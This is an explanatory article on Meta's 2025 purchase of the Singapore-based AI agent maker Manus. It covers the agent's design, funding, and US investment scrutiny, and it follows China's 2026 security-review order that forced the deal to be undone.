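# Meta's acquisition of Manus and its maker, Butterfly Effect

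## Butterfly Effect and its Manus agent before the sale

Manus is an AI agent that uses a language model to plan tasks and carry them out with tools such as a web browser, program code and files. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in China and by late 2025 ran the product from Singapore. On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The press put the price at more than $2 billion. China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the acquisition on 27 April 2026 and ordered the parties to withdraw it. Meta and Manus spent the summer undoing the deal, and on 1 September 2026 Manus resumed independent operations with its founders still in charge.

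### The founders and their first product

Xiao Hong, the chief executive, founded the software company Wuhan Nightingale Technology around 2015, and Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology followed in April 2022, according to a legal analysis on the website of Chambers, a publisher of guides to law firms. Butterfly Effect's first product was Monica, a browser extension that let users translate, summarise and write with several companies' language models through one interface. Xiao always meant it for customers abroad. Monica was making a profit by 2024, with a user base of over ten million, according to The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly offered about $30 million for the whole company that year, and Xiao turned it down.

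Two other founders joined him for Manus. Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, had built the Mammoth web browser at 17 and later a search engine, Magi. Zhang Tao took charge of the product. Song (宋, 2026) writes in *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, that Xiao cared about turning existing models into something people would pay for, while Ji decided what the product should be and had little wish to manage a large organisation.

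Ji also drew on his experience at his previous startup, where he had trained language models from scratch. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, recalls that GPT-3 and similar general models made his own irrelevant overnight. So Butterfly Effect would pay to use the best foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, instead of building its own. It would work on everything around them, especially the information given to the model at each step. The team could then ship improvements in hours instead of weeks, and Manus would improve whenever another company released a better model.

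Work on the agent began in October 2024. Zhang has traced the idea to watching people who could not program use Cursor, an AI code editor. According to ZenML's *Building an AI Agent Platform with Cloud-Based Virtual Machines and Extended Context* (2025), a summary of a talk by Zhang, they kept accepting the suggested code without reading it and looked only at the result, which raised the question of whether they needed to see the code.

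Butterfly Effect released Manus on 6 March 2025 as an invitation-only preview, with a video in which the agent screened résumés and analysed stocks. The timing helped because DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had unsettled Silicon Valley in January with a cheap and competitive model, and people were looking for the next one. More than two million people joined the waiting list, according to *Meta Moves to Buy Agent Tech*, and some invitation codes sold for over 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). Early users had mixed opinions. *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead* (Rai, Zhu and Chan, 2025) reported praise for the quality of the output and complaints about slowness, crashes and factual mistakes. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product".

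### How Manus handles a request

Butterfly Effect once asked Manus for office space in Tokyo and nearby housing for 40 employees. *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers* (Tizkova) describes a planner that first splits such a request into subtasks and executors that then work through them. Both the planner and the executors use language models from other companies. In the week after the launch, Ji said that Manus ran on Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and on versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, that his team had fine-tuned, meaning trained a little further for its own purposes. Amazon's cloud business announced that by December 2025 Manus was also getting models through Bedrock, a service for renting them (AWS, 2025).

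Manus then gives each task an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre with its own files, browser and command line. The team first tried Docker, a common way of packaging software, but it took 10 to 20 seconds to start and lacked the full functions of an operating system. The replacement, from Tizkova's company E2B, starts in about 150 milliseconds. Because the work happens remotely, the user can close the laptop and wait for a notification, and a bad command damages only a disposable machine.

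The model then works in a loop, reading the request and the record of everything done so far and choosing one action from 27 tools, such as opening a page, running a command or editing a file. The virtual machine executes the action, and the result goes at the end of the record, which the model rereads before choosing its next action. An average task takes around 50 tool calls, according to Ji. For a web page, the model receives the visible text, a screenshot, and a second screenshot with boxes around the clickable elements.

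This rereading costs money, since the model takes in about 100 tokens (fragments of words) for every one it writes. Ji's main remedy is to leave the earlier part of the record unchanged so that the model's provider can reuse earlier computation. With Claude Sonnet, reused input cost $0.30 per million tokens at the time, compared with $3 for fresh input. According to Zhang, Manus still spent $1 million on Claude in the first 14 days after launch.

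In long loops, the model also loses track of its task. To keep the goal at the end of the record, where the model is least likely to overlook it, Manus keeps a to-do file and rewrites it as it completes steps. It saves long documents as files on the virtual machine and keeps only their locations in the record. Failed actions stay in the record too, so that the model is less likely to repeat them.

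The user gets a finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a working website. The Tokyo request took 24 minutes and produced a site with a map of ten offices, each paired with accommodation. The company eventually took an office about 200 metres from one of the suggestions. That story comes from a founder's talk, and much of the technical detail comes from suppliers with an interest in promoting Manus as a customer, so both are best read alongside the testers' complaints from launch week.

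Butterfly Effect's choice of models also limited where it could sell Manus. Zhang said that before the launch the team had tested every model it could get, and that only Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept working through a long task; the others stopped after one to three rounds and reported the task complete. TechNode's *Manus AI reports $90 million annualized revenue* (2025) explains that Manus operated only in overseas markets because Claude was not available in China. A version for China would have needed a Chinese model, and Butterfly Effect announced a partnership with Alibaba to build that version.

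### Investors and revenue

Butterfly Effect's early funding came largely from Chinese investors. Fortune (2025) lists three reported backers: Tencent, the company behind WeChat; ZhenFund, an early-stage investor; and HSG, the former Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital. They and others had invested a little over $10 million before the launch, according to Chinese press reports. In April 2025, Benchmark, a Silicon Valley firm that had backed eBay, Twitter and Uber early on, led a $75 million round. The three Chinese investors reportedly took part again. Butterfly Effect confirmed the $75 million and a board seat for Benchmark partner Chetan Puttagunta, but it never confirmed the valuation of about $500 million reported in the press.

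On 20 August 2025 Ji announced a revenue run rate of $90 million, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year. The figure covered all of Butterfly Effect, and most of it came from Manus subscriptions, according to KrASIA's *Manus maker reports USD 90 million run rate* (2025). On 17 December Manus reported a run rate of more than $125 million, including over $100 million in recurring subscription revenue.

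These are the company's own figures. A run rate of $125 million means that about $10 million was coming in per month, not that the company had already collected $125 million. The December announcement also cited growth of more than 20% a month since the release of version 1.5, but an increase from $90 million to $125 million in four months is about 9% a month. Both can be true if most of the growth came late. These figures don't measure profit, and a company that rents its models pays for them every time a customer uses the product.

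### The US Treasury's review

The Benchmark round got the company into trouble in Washington first. The Outbound Investment Security Program, a set of American rules in force since 2 January 2025, restricts investment in AI and other sensitive technologies in "countries of concern", including China. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that investors do not apply for clearance but must work out for themselves whether the rules prohibit a deal, require them to notify the Treasury, or do not cover it. Benchmark concluded that the rules did not cover Manus and did not notify the Treasury.

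The Treasury then asked about Benchmark's investment, as Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported on 9 May. Several law firms had reportedly advised Benchmark that the money would not advance Chinese AI, because Manus trained no foundation models and was merely a "wrapper" around other companies' models. They had also reportedly argued that Manus was not technically Chinese, since its parent was incorporated in the Cayman Islands, its staff worked in several countries, and its data was stored on Western companies' servers outside China.

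The wrapper argument has some merit, but the details of the rules complicate it. They apply to companies that "develop" an AI system, which for the Treasury includes designing one or substantially modifying somebody else's model. Manus fine-tuned some of its models. The exemption for fine-tuning covers only internal, non-commercial use, as the law firm Pillsbury points out, and Butterfly Effect was selling subscriptions. Benchmark's better defence may have been that developing a system is not enough to trigger the rules. The system must also be meant for certain uses, such as military ones or mass surveillance, or its training must have taken more than a set amount of computing power. LexBlog gives the threshold for notification as 10^23 operations. But for a system that combines several pre-trained models, the Treasury adds up the computing power that went into each, so training that Alibaba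 had paid for might have counted towards Manus's total.

The Cayman argument looks weak on its own. The rules cover any company with its headquarters or principal place of business in a country of concern, wherever it is registered. Chinese ownership or control of the board can also be enough. In April 2025, the founders still lived in China and most of the engineers worked there.

In its December update, the company said it raised the $75 million "prior to our launch", but the press reported the round in late April, seven weeks after the launch. The rules apply only to deals completed on or after 2 January 2025, so they would not have covered the round if it had closed earlier. None of the reported arguments relied on this, which suggests that the deal closed on or after that date.

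The political reaction was harsher than the legal one. Republican senators accused Benchmark of effectively helping the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark's Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025), and Delian Asparouhov of the rival firm Founders Fund compared the investment to funding the Russian space program in 1972. A violation could have cost Benchmark up to twice the value of its investment, and the Treasury could seek a forced sale of the stake. The concern largely faded, and *Wall Street Journal* sources cited by The Decoder credit the company's next step with calming the regulators.

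### The move to Singapore

Butterfly Effect's three founders moved from China to Singapore in May 2025, and the company's headquarters followed. Of its roughly 120 employees in China, the company chose about 40 core staff to relocate and laid off most of the others. It shelved the Chinese version of Manus it had planned with Alibaba, blocked access to Manus from mainland China and closed its Chinese social media accounts. The founders had already refused money from Chinese local governments because they feared such ties would draw scrutiny in the West.

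The company publicly attributed the cuts to operating efficiency. Song, apparently drawing on people close to events, instead reports that Benchmark demanded that Manus eliminate its presence in China, while Chinese regulators did not want engineers leaving the country in large numbers. Caught between the two, management could at one point plan only two weeks ahead. Singapore's limited supply of work visas made things worse, because a place could stay blocked for a long time even if the employee who took it soon left. Song's report is the only source for Benchmark's demand, though the demand fits what the company did.

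By December Manus had 105 people in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. It looked Singaporean to customers, but Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology still existed as a Chinese company. Xiao had held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025, and its engineers had reportedly developed the early version of Manus. The Singapore company that operated the product, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., dated from around 2023, well before the move. A Cayman holding company may have owned it, though Chambers could not verify the holding company's name from public records.

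## What Meta paid for Manus, and why it wanted it

### The terms

Meta announced the purchase without disclosing the price. In December 2025 it confirmed that Manus would keep selling subscriptions through its own app and website, and that Meta would build the agent into its consumer and business products, including the Meta AI assistant. Manus told customers that it would keep operating from Singapore, and Xiao promised that neither the product nor "how decisions are made" would change.

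On 30 December, a Meta spokesperson said that no Chinese ownership would remain after the sale and that Manus would end its services and operations in China, according to Associated Press' *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). The company's Chinese investors would therefore have to sell their entire stakes. The assurance suited Washington, where senators had attacked Benchmark over Manus in the spring. The promise about operations is harder to interpret, because Manus had already blocked users in mainland China. Presumably only the Beijing company and any staff it still had remained there.

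The reported financial terms all come from unnamed press sources. Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) put the value at more than $2 billion and reported that the two sides agreed in about ten days. If those ten days ended with the announcement, talks began around 19 December, two days after Manus published its $125 million run rate. Siegler's commentary on the deal, *Manus*, quotes two other newspapers. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported more than $2 billion, and its sources said Manus was already trying to raise money at a $2 billion valuation when Meta approached. A source close to the deal gave *Nikkei Asia* a range of $2 billion to $3 billion, and The Decoder used the top of that range in its headline.

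### What the price works out to

On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 28 January, chief financial officer Susan Li forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. Capital spending here mostly means data centres, servers and networks. The table compares the reported price of Manus with that forecast and with the company's own figures.

| Measure | At $2 billion | At $3 billion |
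|---|---|---|
| Revenue run rate of $125 million | 16 times | 24 times |
| Recurring subscriptions of $100 million a year | 20 times | 30 times |
| Reported April 2025 valuation of $500 million | 4 times | 6 times |
| Staff of 105 | $19 million each | $29 million each |
| Meta's planned 2026 capital spending | 1.5–1.7% | 2.2–2.6% |

Manus was growing, which makes a price of sixteen times revenue less steep than it would be for a company with flat sales. At its average growth rate over the previous four months, its run rate would have reached about $335 million a year later, making $2 billion about six times revenue. At the 20% monthly growth Manus reported for its latest version, the run rate would have passed $1.1 billion, though very few companies sustain that rate for a year.

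Meta may also have paid little more than the going rate. If the price was at the low end of the range, Meta bought the whole company at about the valuation Manus was seeking for the sale of a minority stake, although buyers normally pay extra for control. But investors may not have agreed to that valuation, so Meta's offer may have been better than anything else available.

The earlier investors did well in either case. If the April figure of $500 million included the new money, the $75 million round bought 15% of the company. That stake would have been worth $300 million in a $2 billion sale eight months later. Siegler thought the political risk had made Benchmark's investment look questionable, but after the sale he called it a savvy bet.

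The $2 billion price was small for Meta, equal to about six days of its planned capital spending for 2026. In April, Meta (2026) raised that spending forecast by $10 billion, several times the price of Manus, mainly because it expected to pay more for components.

Data centres and companies are different kinds of purchase, though, so the comparison shows only that Meta could easily afford Manus. The deal was large compared with Meta's other acquisitions. InvestSkill's *META 10-K Deep Dive*, an AI-generated guide to Meta's annual report, gives cash spending on acquisitions as $4.2 billion in 2025 and $270 million in 2024. Meta counts its biggest AI deal of 2025, a $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, separately because it took only a 49% stake. Scale AI is an AI data company whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to help lead its superintelligence team.

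### Whether the sale had closed

Accounts differ on whether Meta completed the purchase. This mattered once China ordered the parties to withdraw it, because if the deal had closed, Meta would have to give the company back rather than just abandon the purchase.

Most of the December reports describe an agreement to buy Manus rather than a completed purchase. Bloomberg wrote that Meta "has agreed to buy" the company, and *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup* (Smith, 2025) used similar words. Associated Press credited the *Wall Street Journal* with reporting that Meta had closed the deal. But Siegler quotes the *Journal* as writing that Meta "is closing the deal at more than $2 billion", which may mean only that the two sides were settling on that price. In June 2026, Quartz (2026) treated the sale as completed, while other accounts still called it proposed.

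The companies' behaviour suggests that Meta had taken control of Manus. In January, Meta's executives talked about Manus as owners would, with plans to keep its existing business running and expand its subscriptions. When the two companies separated, according to Barchart, Meta blocked Manus staff from its internal systems and told its own employees to move their projects off Manus. So Meta employees had been using the agent for their work, and Manus staff had had access to Meta's internal systems, which buyers do not usually give to a company they have yet to acquire.

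When a company completes an acquisition, it records whatever it paid above the value of the target's assets as goodwill. Manus rented its models and machines, so goodwill would probably make up much of its price. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that goodwill rose by only $214 million in the first quarter of 2026, from $24,534 million to $24,748 million. That makes a closing between January and March unlikely, unless Meta assigned most of the price to other assets, such as software and customer relationships, or to future pay for the staff.

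A closing in the last days of December would fit the figures better. Goodwill rose by about $3.9 billion over 2025, according to InvestSkill. That is enough to include Manus, but Meta's other acquisitions that year could explain the increase too. The figures also fit a sale that had not formally closed by the end of March.

Meta's quarterly report offers only weak evidence about the price of Manus or whether the deal had closed. It lists $2,169 million of acquisition costs that Meta had taken on but not yet paid, compared with $159 million a year earlier. This is close to the reported price, and it is what one would see if Meta had taken over Manus and still owed the sellers most of the money. But the figure covers all purchases of businesses and intangible assets, and Meta does not connect it to Manus. Meta had also just bought Dreamer, a consumer AI startup that an analyst mentioned on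 the April call. The cash figure is a little more informative. Meta paid $372 million for all its acquisitions in the quarter, so it cannot have paid $2 billion in cash for Manus during those three months.

The two companies' behaviour suggests that the sale was completed, probably around the turn of the year, but there is no closing date from Meta to confirm this.

### Meta's stated reasons

Meta published the announcement on its pages for business customers, under the title "Manus Joins Meta: Accelerating AI Innovation for Businesses". Meta promised to bring the agent to billions of people and to offer the existing service to many more businesses. Manus described its role as an "execution layer", meaning the software that turns a model's abilities into finished work.

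On the January earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that agents were starting to "really work" and that Meta's goal was personal superintelligence, its name for very capable AI personalized to serve each user. He argued that much of an agent's value comes from what it can access about the person using it, and Meta's products already hold people's history, interests, content and relationships.

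Neither Zuckerberg nor Li mentioned Manus in their prepared remarks. Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, later asked where the long-term returns on this investment would come from. Zuckerberg talked about better recommendations and advertising, subscriptions and shopping, then noticed that they had left out Manus. He called it a good example of a new opportunity, since a significant number of businesses already paid for the tool. He said Meta could build it into the software that companies use to manage their advertising and their presence on its platforms, and so reach "many, many millions of businesses".

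Li gave her reasons later that day on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), when Tom Champion of Piper Sandler asked for "a Manus for dummies". She said Meta would leave the existing Manus business as it was and use the technology in the agents it was building for businesses, which she expected to become a major source of new revenue. She also expected Manus to make Meta's AI tools more effective in general, and she praised the team. Chad Heaton, the vice president of finance, had already named Manus as one of the subscriptions through which Meta hoped to earn money from AI.

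The business agents that Li had in mind were still simple. They could answer questions such as whether a shop had a product in stock. Meta had introduced them in Mexico and the Philippines, where they held more than a million conversations a week with customers on its messaging apps. Meta also wanted them to complete tasks inside WhatsApp, and Butterfly Effect had spent a year learning how to make Manus carry out tasks with many steps.

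### Superintelligence or business software

Based on these statements, Meta may have bought Manus as part of its superintelligence effort or as a product to sell to businesses.

Manus's reported place inside Meta suggests that Meta wanted it more for business than for AI research. Xiao was to report to Javier Olivan, the chief operating officer, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources. Had research been the main aim, Wang would have been the more natural boss. Siegler also concluded that Meta was creating a new business arm. But Meta never confirmed the reporting line, and Smith wrote that the roughly 100 employees would join Meta's broader AI organisation. Both could be true if Xiao reported to Olivan while his engineers worked with Wang's. Wang also welcomed the deal publicly, though Siegler suspected that Meta wanted him to do this to prevent talk of internal rivalry.

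The interpretation that Meta bought Manus to further its superintelligence effort is based on Zuckerberg's remarks about agents in general. In April he called them "the product vehicle" for delivering the abilities of Meta's models to people. Manus had a working system for turning a capable model into an agent that can book, search, write and build, and its engineers knew from experience how such systems fail on long tasks.

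But Manus had little to offer the rest of the plan. It trained no foundation models, and Zuckerberg considered Meta's own models essential. He said on the January call that he expected the best AI would not always be available to everyone through an API, which lets one company's software use another's model. In his view, a company that wanted to shape future products therefore had to control the underlying technology. Manus, which people used largely for office work, also lacked the personal data that he thought made agents valuable.

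The evidence from December and January better supports the view that Meta wanted Manus for business use. Meta addressed the announcement to businesses, and Zuckerberg himself brought up Manus when answering a question about revenue. Meta also wanted to reach consumers, but later, since it promised to put the agent into Meta AI.

By the 29 April call, the emphasis had shifted to consumers. Li said the personal superintelligence agent was a consumer product for now, and Zuckerberg wanted one simple enough to give to his mother. Weekly conversations with business agents had grown to more than ten million, but most businesses still used the agents for free. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how Manus mattered to Meta's strategy and where the deal stood. China had prohibited the deal two days earlier, and Li replied only that Meta was "still working through the details".

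### A working business or a layer over other companies' models

Commentators at the time thought Manus appealed to Meta mainly for commercial reasons. Siegler pointed out that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold AI to customers directly and through their cloud services, while Meta earned money from it only indirectly, through better advertising. That made Meta's spending harder to justify to investors. Buying Manus would give Meta a product, paying users and a team, which he called "an AI business overnight".

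Manus's business was tiny by Meta's standards. Its run rate of $125 million is about $31 million a quarter, which would have added about 0.05% to Meta's revenue of $59.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Advertising on Meta's apps brought in $58.1 billion of that revenue. Li put the revenue run rate of Meta's video generation tools for advertisers at $10 billion, 80 times that of Manus. Zuckerberg expected advertising to remain by far the most important source of growth for the next couple of years.

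So the purchase made commercial sense only if Meta could sell Manus to far more customers than Manus could reach alone. Meta had the customers, but it had a poor record of selling software to companies. Siegler recalled that Workplace, Meta's earlier attempt, never really succeeded, and noted that Google's cloud business took off only after Google hired Thomas Kurian from Oracle to run it. The customers Zuckerberg described were small firms that already buy advertising from Meta, and they may be easier to persuade than large corporations.

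Manus brought in $100 million a year from customers who could have paid Anthropic for Claude directly, so they evidently valued what Manus added. That is a partial answer to the main objection, that Manus was a layer over other companies' models.

However, revenue does not show what the layer cost to run. Manus reported in December that its agent had processed more than 147 trillion tokens. At the Claude Sonnet prices that Ji had quoted, reading that many tokens would cost about $44 million if the provider could reuse earlier computation for all of them, and about $441 million if it could reuse none. Even if Manus had earned at its December rate since launch, it would have taken in only about $100 million by the end of the year. The real bill may have been lower, because Manus also used other models and large customers often negotiate discounts. But the estimate leaves out the cost of the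 text the models generated, the virtual machines and the staff. The published figures are consistent with either a healthy margin or a loss on every customer.

Manus's dependence on its model suppliers was a second weakness, and the sale made it worse. Anthropic and Alibaba would now be supplying Meta, a competitor, instead of a startup, and Siegler doubted that they would want to continue. He assumed that Meta would eventually run Manus on its own models. Ji's design allowed for this, provided the new model could keep working through long tasks.

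In December 2025, Meta had no obvious model of its own to run Manus. Its new lab was about six months old, and Zuckerberg told investors in January that the lab's first models would arrive over the coming months. The first, Muse Spark, was out by the April call. Zuckerberg said on that call that his product teams had until then built prototypes on Meta's older models or on other companies' models. So for its first months under Meta, Manus would have had to keep buying from the competitors whose models Zuckerberg did not want to depend on.

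## How the Chinese government came to prohibit the sale

### From the first statement to the order

The Chinese government first commented on the sale on 8 January 2026, ten days after the announcement, when a reporter asked the Ministry of Commerce whether it was checking the deal for breaches of export controls. The ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, replied that companies must follow Chinese law when they invest abroad, export technology, transfer data across borders or take part in cross-border mergers. He then said the ministry and other departments would assess the deal under the laws on export control, technology import and export, and overseas investment, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026). The legal analysis published by Chambers lists five areas of law because it also includes data transfer and mergers,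 from the spokesman's general reminder.

The main issue at that stage was export licensing. The *Financial Times* reported that officials were asking whether Manus had needed a licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell itself to Meta. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade law expert, had already called for an investigation on his blog. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* suggested that China might not penalise Manus in the end, since the company seemed to have left the country completely.

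In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) summoned Xiao and Ji to a meeting in Beijing. Officials then told the two men that they could travel within China but not leave it, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Kaur's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026). The reports did not name Zhang, the third founder. The *Wall Street Journal* instead reported that the men were advised to stay for the time being, with no formal ban. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

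The officials asked about foreign investment rules and the group's companies inside China, according to OODA Loop's *China reviews $2bn Manus sale to Meta*. So the inquiry had apparently widened from export licences, which the Ministry of Commerce handles, to foreign investment, where the NDRC could block a deal.

On 27 April, in a single sentence, the NDRC's office for security reviews prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw from it. The office gave no reasons and did not name Meta, as Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted. Meta repeated its March statement to Reuters that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". Manus did not respond to the news agency's request for comment.

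### How a security review works

The office, which the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce lead jointly, acted under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in January 2021. According to the English text in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, a United Nations database, the measures require foreign investors to file in advance for two groups of investments. The first is investments in defence industries or near military facilities, whatever the size of the stake. The second is investments in important sectors that bear on national security, including energy, finance, information technology, internet services and "key technologies", but only if the investor gains actual control.

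Under the *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020), as translated by Baker McKenzie, an investor has control if it holds at least half of the equity. A smaller stake also counts if its voting rights give the investor major influence over the board or the shareholders' meeting. So does any other arrangement that gives the investor major influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Meta was buying all of Manus, so the only real question was whether the purchase counted as an investment in China.

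After a filing, the office has 15 working days to decide whether to open a review. A general review can take another 30, and it ends either in clearance or in a special review of up to 60 more. The special review can end in clearance, clearance on conditions that the parties accept in writing, or prohibition. The parties may not go ahead with the investment in the meantime.

These limits add up to 105 working days, but the office can extend a special review, and the time parties spend supplying extra documents does not count. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) puts the maximum at about 150 working days, though the Measures set no cap on extensions. A little over 70 working days passed between the ministry's first statement and the prohibition.

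If the office prohibits an investment that has already gone ahead, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before. Article 35 of China's Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, so they cannot challenge it administratively or in court.

Meta and Manus had not filed, according to the law firm Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). Withers explains that this was common because the Measures set no specific penalty for failing to file and the worst outcome was an order to undo the deal, so most foreign investors and their advisers saw little benefit in filing. In hindsight, not filing looks like a poor choice, since undoing a completed acquisition costs far more than dropping a planned one.

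Under the Measures, the office first orders investors who skip the filing to file, and it can order them to sell if they refuse. The NDRC has not disclosed whether it took this step with Meta.

The Chinese disputes lawyer writing for Chambers doubts that the order came without warning, although press reports called it a surprise. Parties can consult the office before filing, answer its questions, change their plans or offer conditions, so the lawyer thinks a prohibition usually means that they failed to persuade the office or to agree on conditions with it. The March meeting fits this account, but nothing in the order confirms that the two sides negotiated.

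### How the law could reach a Singapore company

The NDRC never explained why an American company's purchase of a Singapore company counted as foreign investment in China. Outside lawyers have tried to reconstruct the argument, and the analysis in Chambers is the most detailed.

The reconstruction starts from the definition of foreign investment, which covers activities that foreign investors conduct "directly or indirectly" within China. The word "indirectly" lets the office look beyond the company whose shares change hands. It would have found that the early work on Manus took place in China, reportedly done by engineers at the Beijing company. The product, technology and much of the team then moved to Singapore, so the office could treat the development, relocation and sale as parts of one continuous project. Meta's purchase gave a foreign company actual control of that project, in a sector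 that the Measures cover. On this view, China's authority came from the work done on its territory, and the sale only triggered the review.

The weak point is the phrase "within China", because it is unclear whether there was still a Chinese business for Meta to buy. Morgan Lewis writes that Manus had dissolved its original Chinese company before the sale. But Meta promised in December to end Manus's operations in China, which implies that some remained, and in March the NDRC reportedly questioned the founders about companies there.

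How far the NDRC stretched the law depends on whether the group Meta bought still controlled a Chinese company. If it did, Meta had indirectly acquired a Chinese company, and a fairly ordinary reading of the Measures would be enough. If it did not, the NDRC was claiming authority over a foreign company because its staff used to work in China. The Measures do not expressly list "overseas transactions" as a form of investment, though another Chinese security review provision, quoted by Mondaq, does. They do cover investment "through other means", but that investment must also take place in China.

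Lawyers also point to the order's wording. *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus project* (Cheng, 2026), a report in the state-run *China Daily*, translates it as a ban on "the foreign acquisition of the Manus project". The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) takes "project" as a sign that officials were concerned with the underlying Chinese business rather than any particular company. But Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) describes a ban on "foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project", where "project" seems to mean the deal itself. The word is too ambiguous to give much support to a theory of jurisdiction.

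Other governments have also intervened in foreign companies' deals. Chambers compares the case with the European Commission's 2001 decision to block General Electric's merger with Honeywell, another American company, and with American efforts to make ByteDance sell TikTok's US business. In 2020 the United States ordered ByteDance to divest that business after reviewing an acquisition ByteDance had completed in 2017.

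Both of those cases had a clearer local connection. European merger rules applied to companies that each had more than €250 million in annual sales in the European Community, and TikTok had about 170 million American users, whereas Manus was not on sale in China. The European and American authorities also gave reasons that the companies could contest in court, and the US Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025. The Chinese government gave Meta no reasons, and Meta could not challenge the decision in court.

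### The laws the government listed but did not apply

The security review is the only procedure the government is known to have applied. It has published no finding that Manus broke the rules on technology exports, data transfers or outbound investment. The data rules would apply if Manus had sent important data or personal information out of China, and the investment rules would apply if a Chinese company had put money, technology or intellectual property into the Singapore company. Withers thinks a transfer of intellectual property to Singapore very likely took place, but no regulator has said it was illegal.

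Technology export was the most widely discussed of these possibilities. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Entry 96, on information processing, includes AI interaction interfaces, but according to Chambers it restricts only those "specifically designed for the Chinese language and minority-nationality languages". Manus was a product for customers abroad, so this part of the entry seems unlikely to cover it.

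The catalogue also restricts technology that uses data analysis to recommend content to individual users. Withers believes that regulators probably put Manus's "agent reasoning engine" in this category. Morgan Lewis disagrees, pointing out that the government added the item in 2020 with recommendation algorithms in mind, and that the catalogue has no specific entry for AI agents, large language models or generative AI. Morgan Lewis's reading is more convincing, because Manus carries out tasks that users give it rather than recommending content to them. Manus's technology may still require a licence, since its details are not public, but nobody has shown that it does.

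Export controls would not have let the government undo the sale, even if it had proved a violation. Officials reportedly also considered merger control. O'Melveny explains that this would have been slow, and that the market regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and a published, reasoned decision. The security review was faster, and the NDRC did not have to explain its decision.

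### Whether Manus was still a Chinese business

Meta did not publish the legal reasoning behind its claim of compliance, but it had a reasonable case. The Measures apply to investment within China, and Meta was buying a Singapore company whose staff and customers were abroad. China had not publicly blocked any foreign acquisition under the Measures in the five years since they took effect, so Meta had no precedent showing that a relocated company might still be covered. Even the Chambers analysis, which is sympathetic to the decision, concedes that nobody can say in advance how much connection to China is enough for the Measures to apply.

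*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) makes the opposing case that Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business and give less weight to where it is registered. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, argues that Manus's technology, founders and engineering skills came from China, and that a new headquarters did not change that. Morgan Lewis adds a practical reason for this approach, which is that allowing the sale would have given other companies a template for avoiding review. The founders left China only about seven months before the sale, which supports this side of the argument.

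Zhou argues less convincingly that Manus's data could raise security concerns if Meta gained access to it, because Manus reportedly depended on large amounts of user, operational and training data connected to China. But Manus sold its service only abroad, trained no foundation models and reportedly stored its data outside China.

Some Chinese data may still have been involved. Manus blocked visitors from mainland China in mid-2025, so some people there could presumably use it before then. Its engineers also fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen models while most of the team still worked in China, and they may have used Chinese data for this. That would support a claim that Manus held some data from China, but would hardly show that it depended on large amounts.

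Zhou's argument about the engineers and their know-how is stronger. The disagreement there is over whether, and for how long, a country keeps a claim on know-how after the people who have it move away. The Measures set no time limit, and the NDRC has not suggested one.

### What the order means for companies that leave China

Critics call moves like Manus's "Singapore-washing". Withers uses the term for Chinese companies that set up headquarters in Singapore to look less Chinese to investors, customers and regulators. The term is unfair to Manus in one respect, because it suggests little more than a change of address, and Manus's core staff did move. But Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, writes that the move also allowed Manus to get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital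 abroad.

Beijing had tolerated the practice for some time, according to Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Germany. She called the Manus case "a major turning point" (Alliance News, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026) and thought the message was mainly for China's own technology leaders. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the ban mirrored American export controls and investment curbs on China. The ban came weeks before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing.

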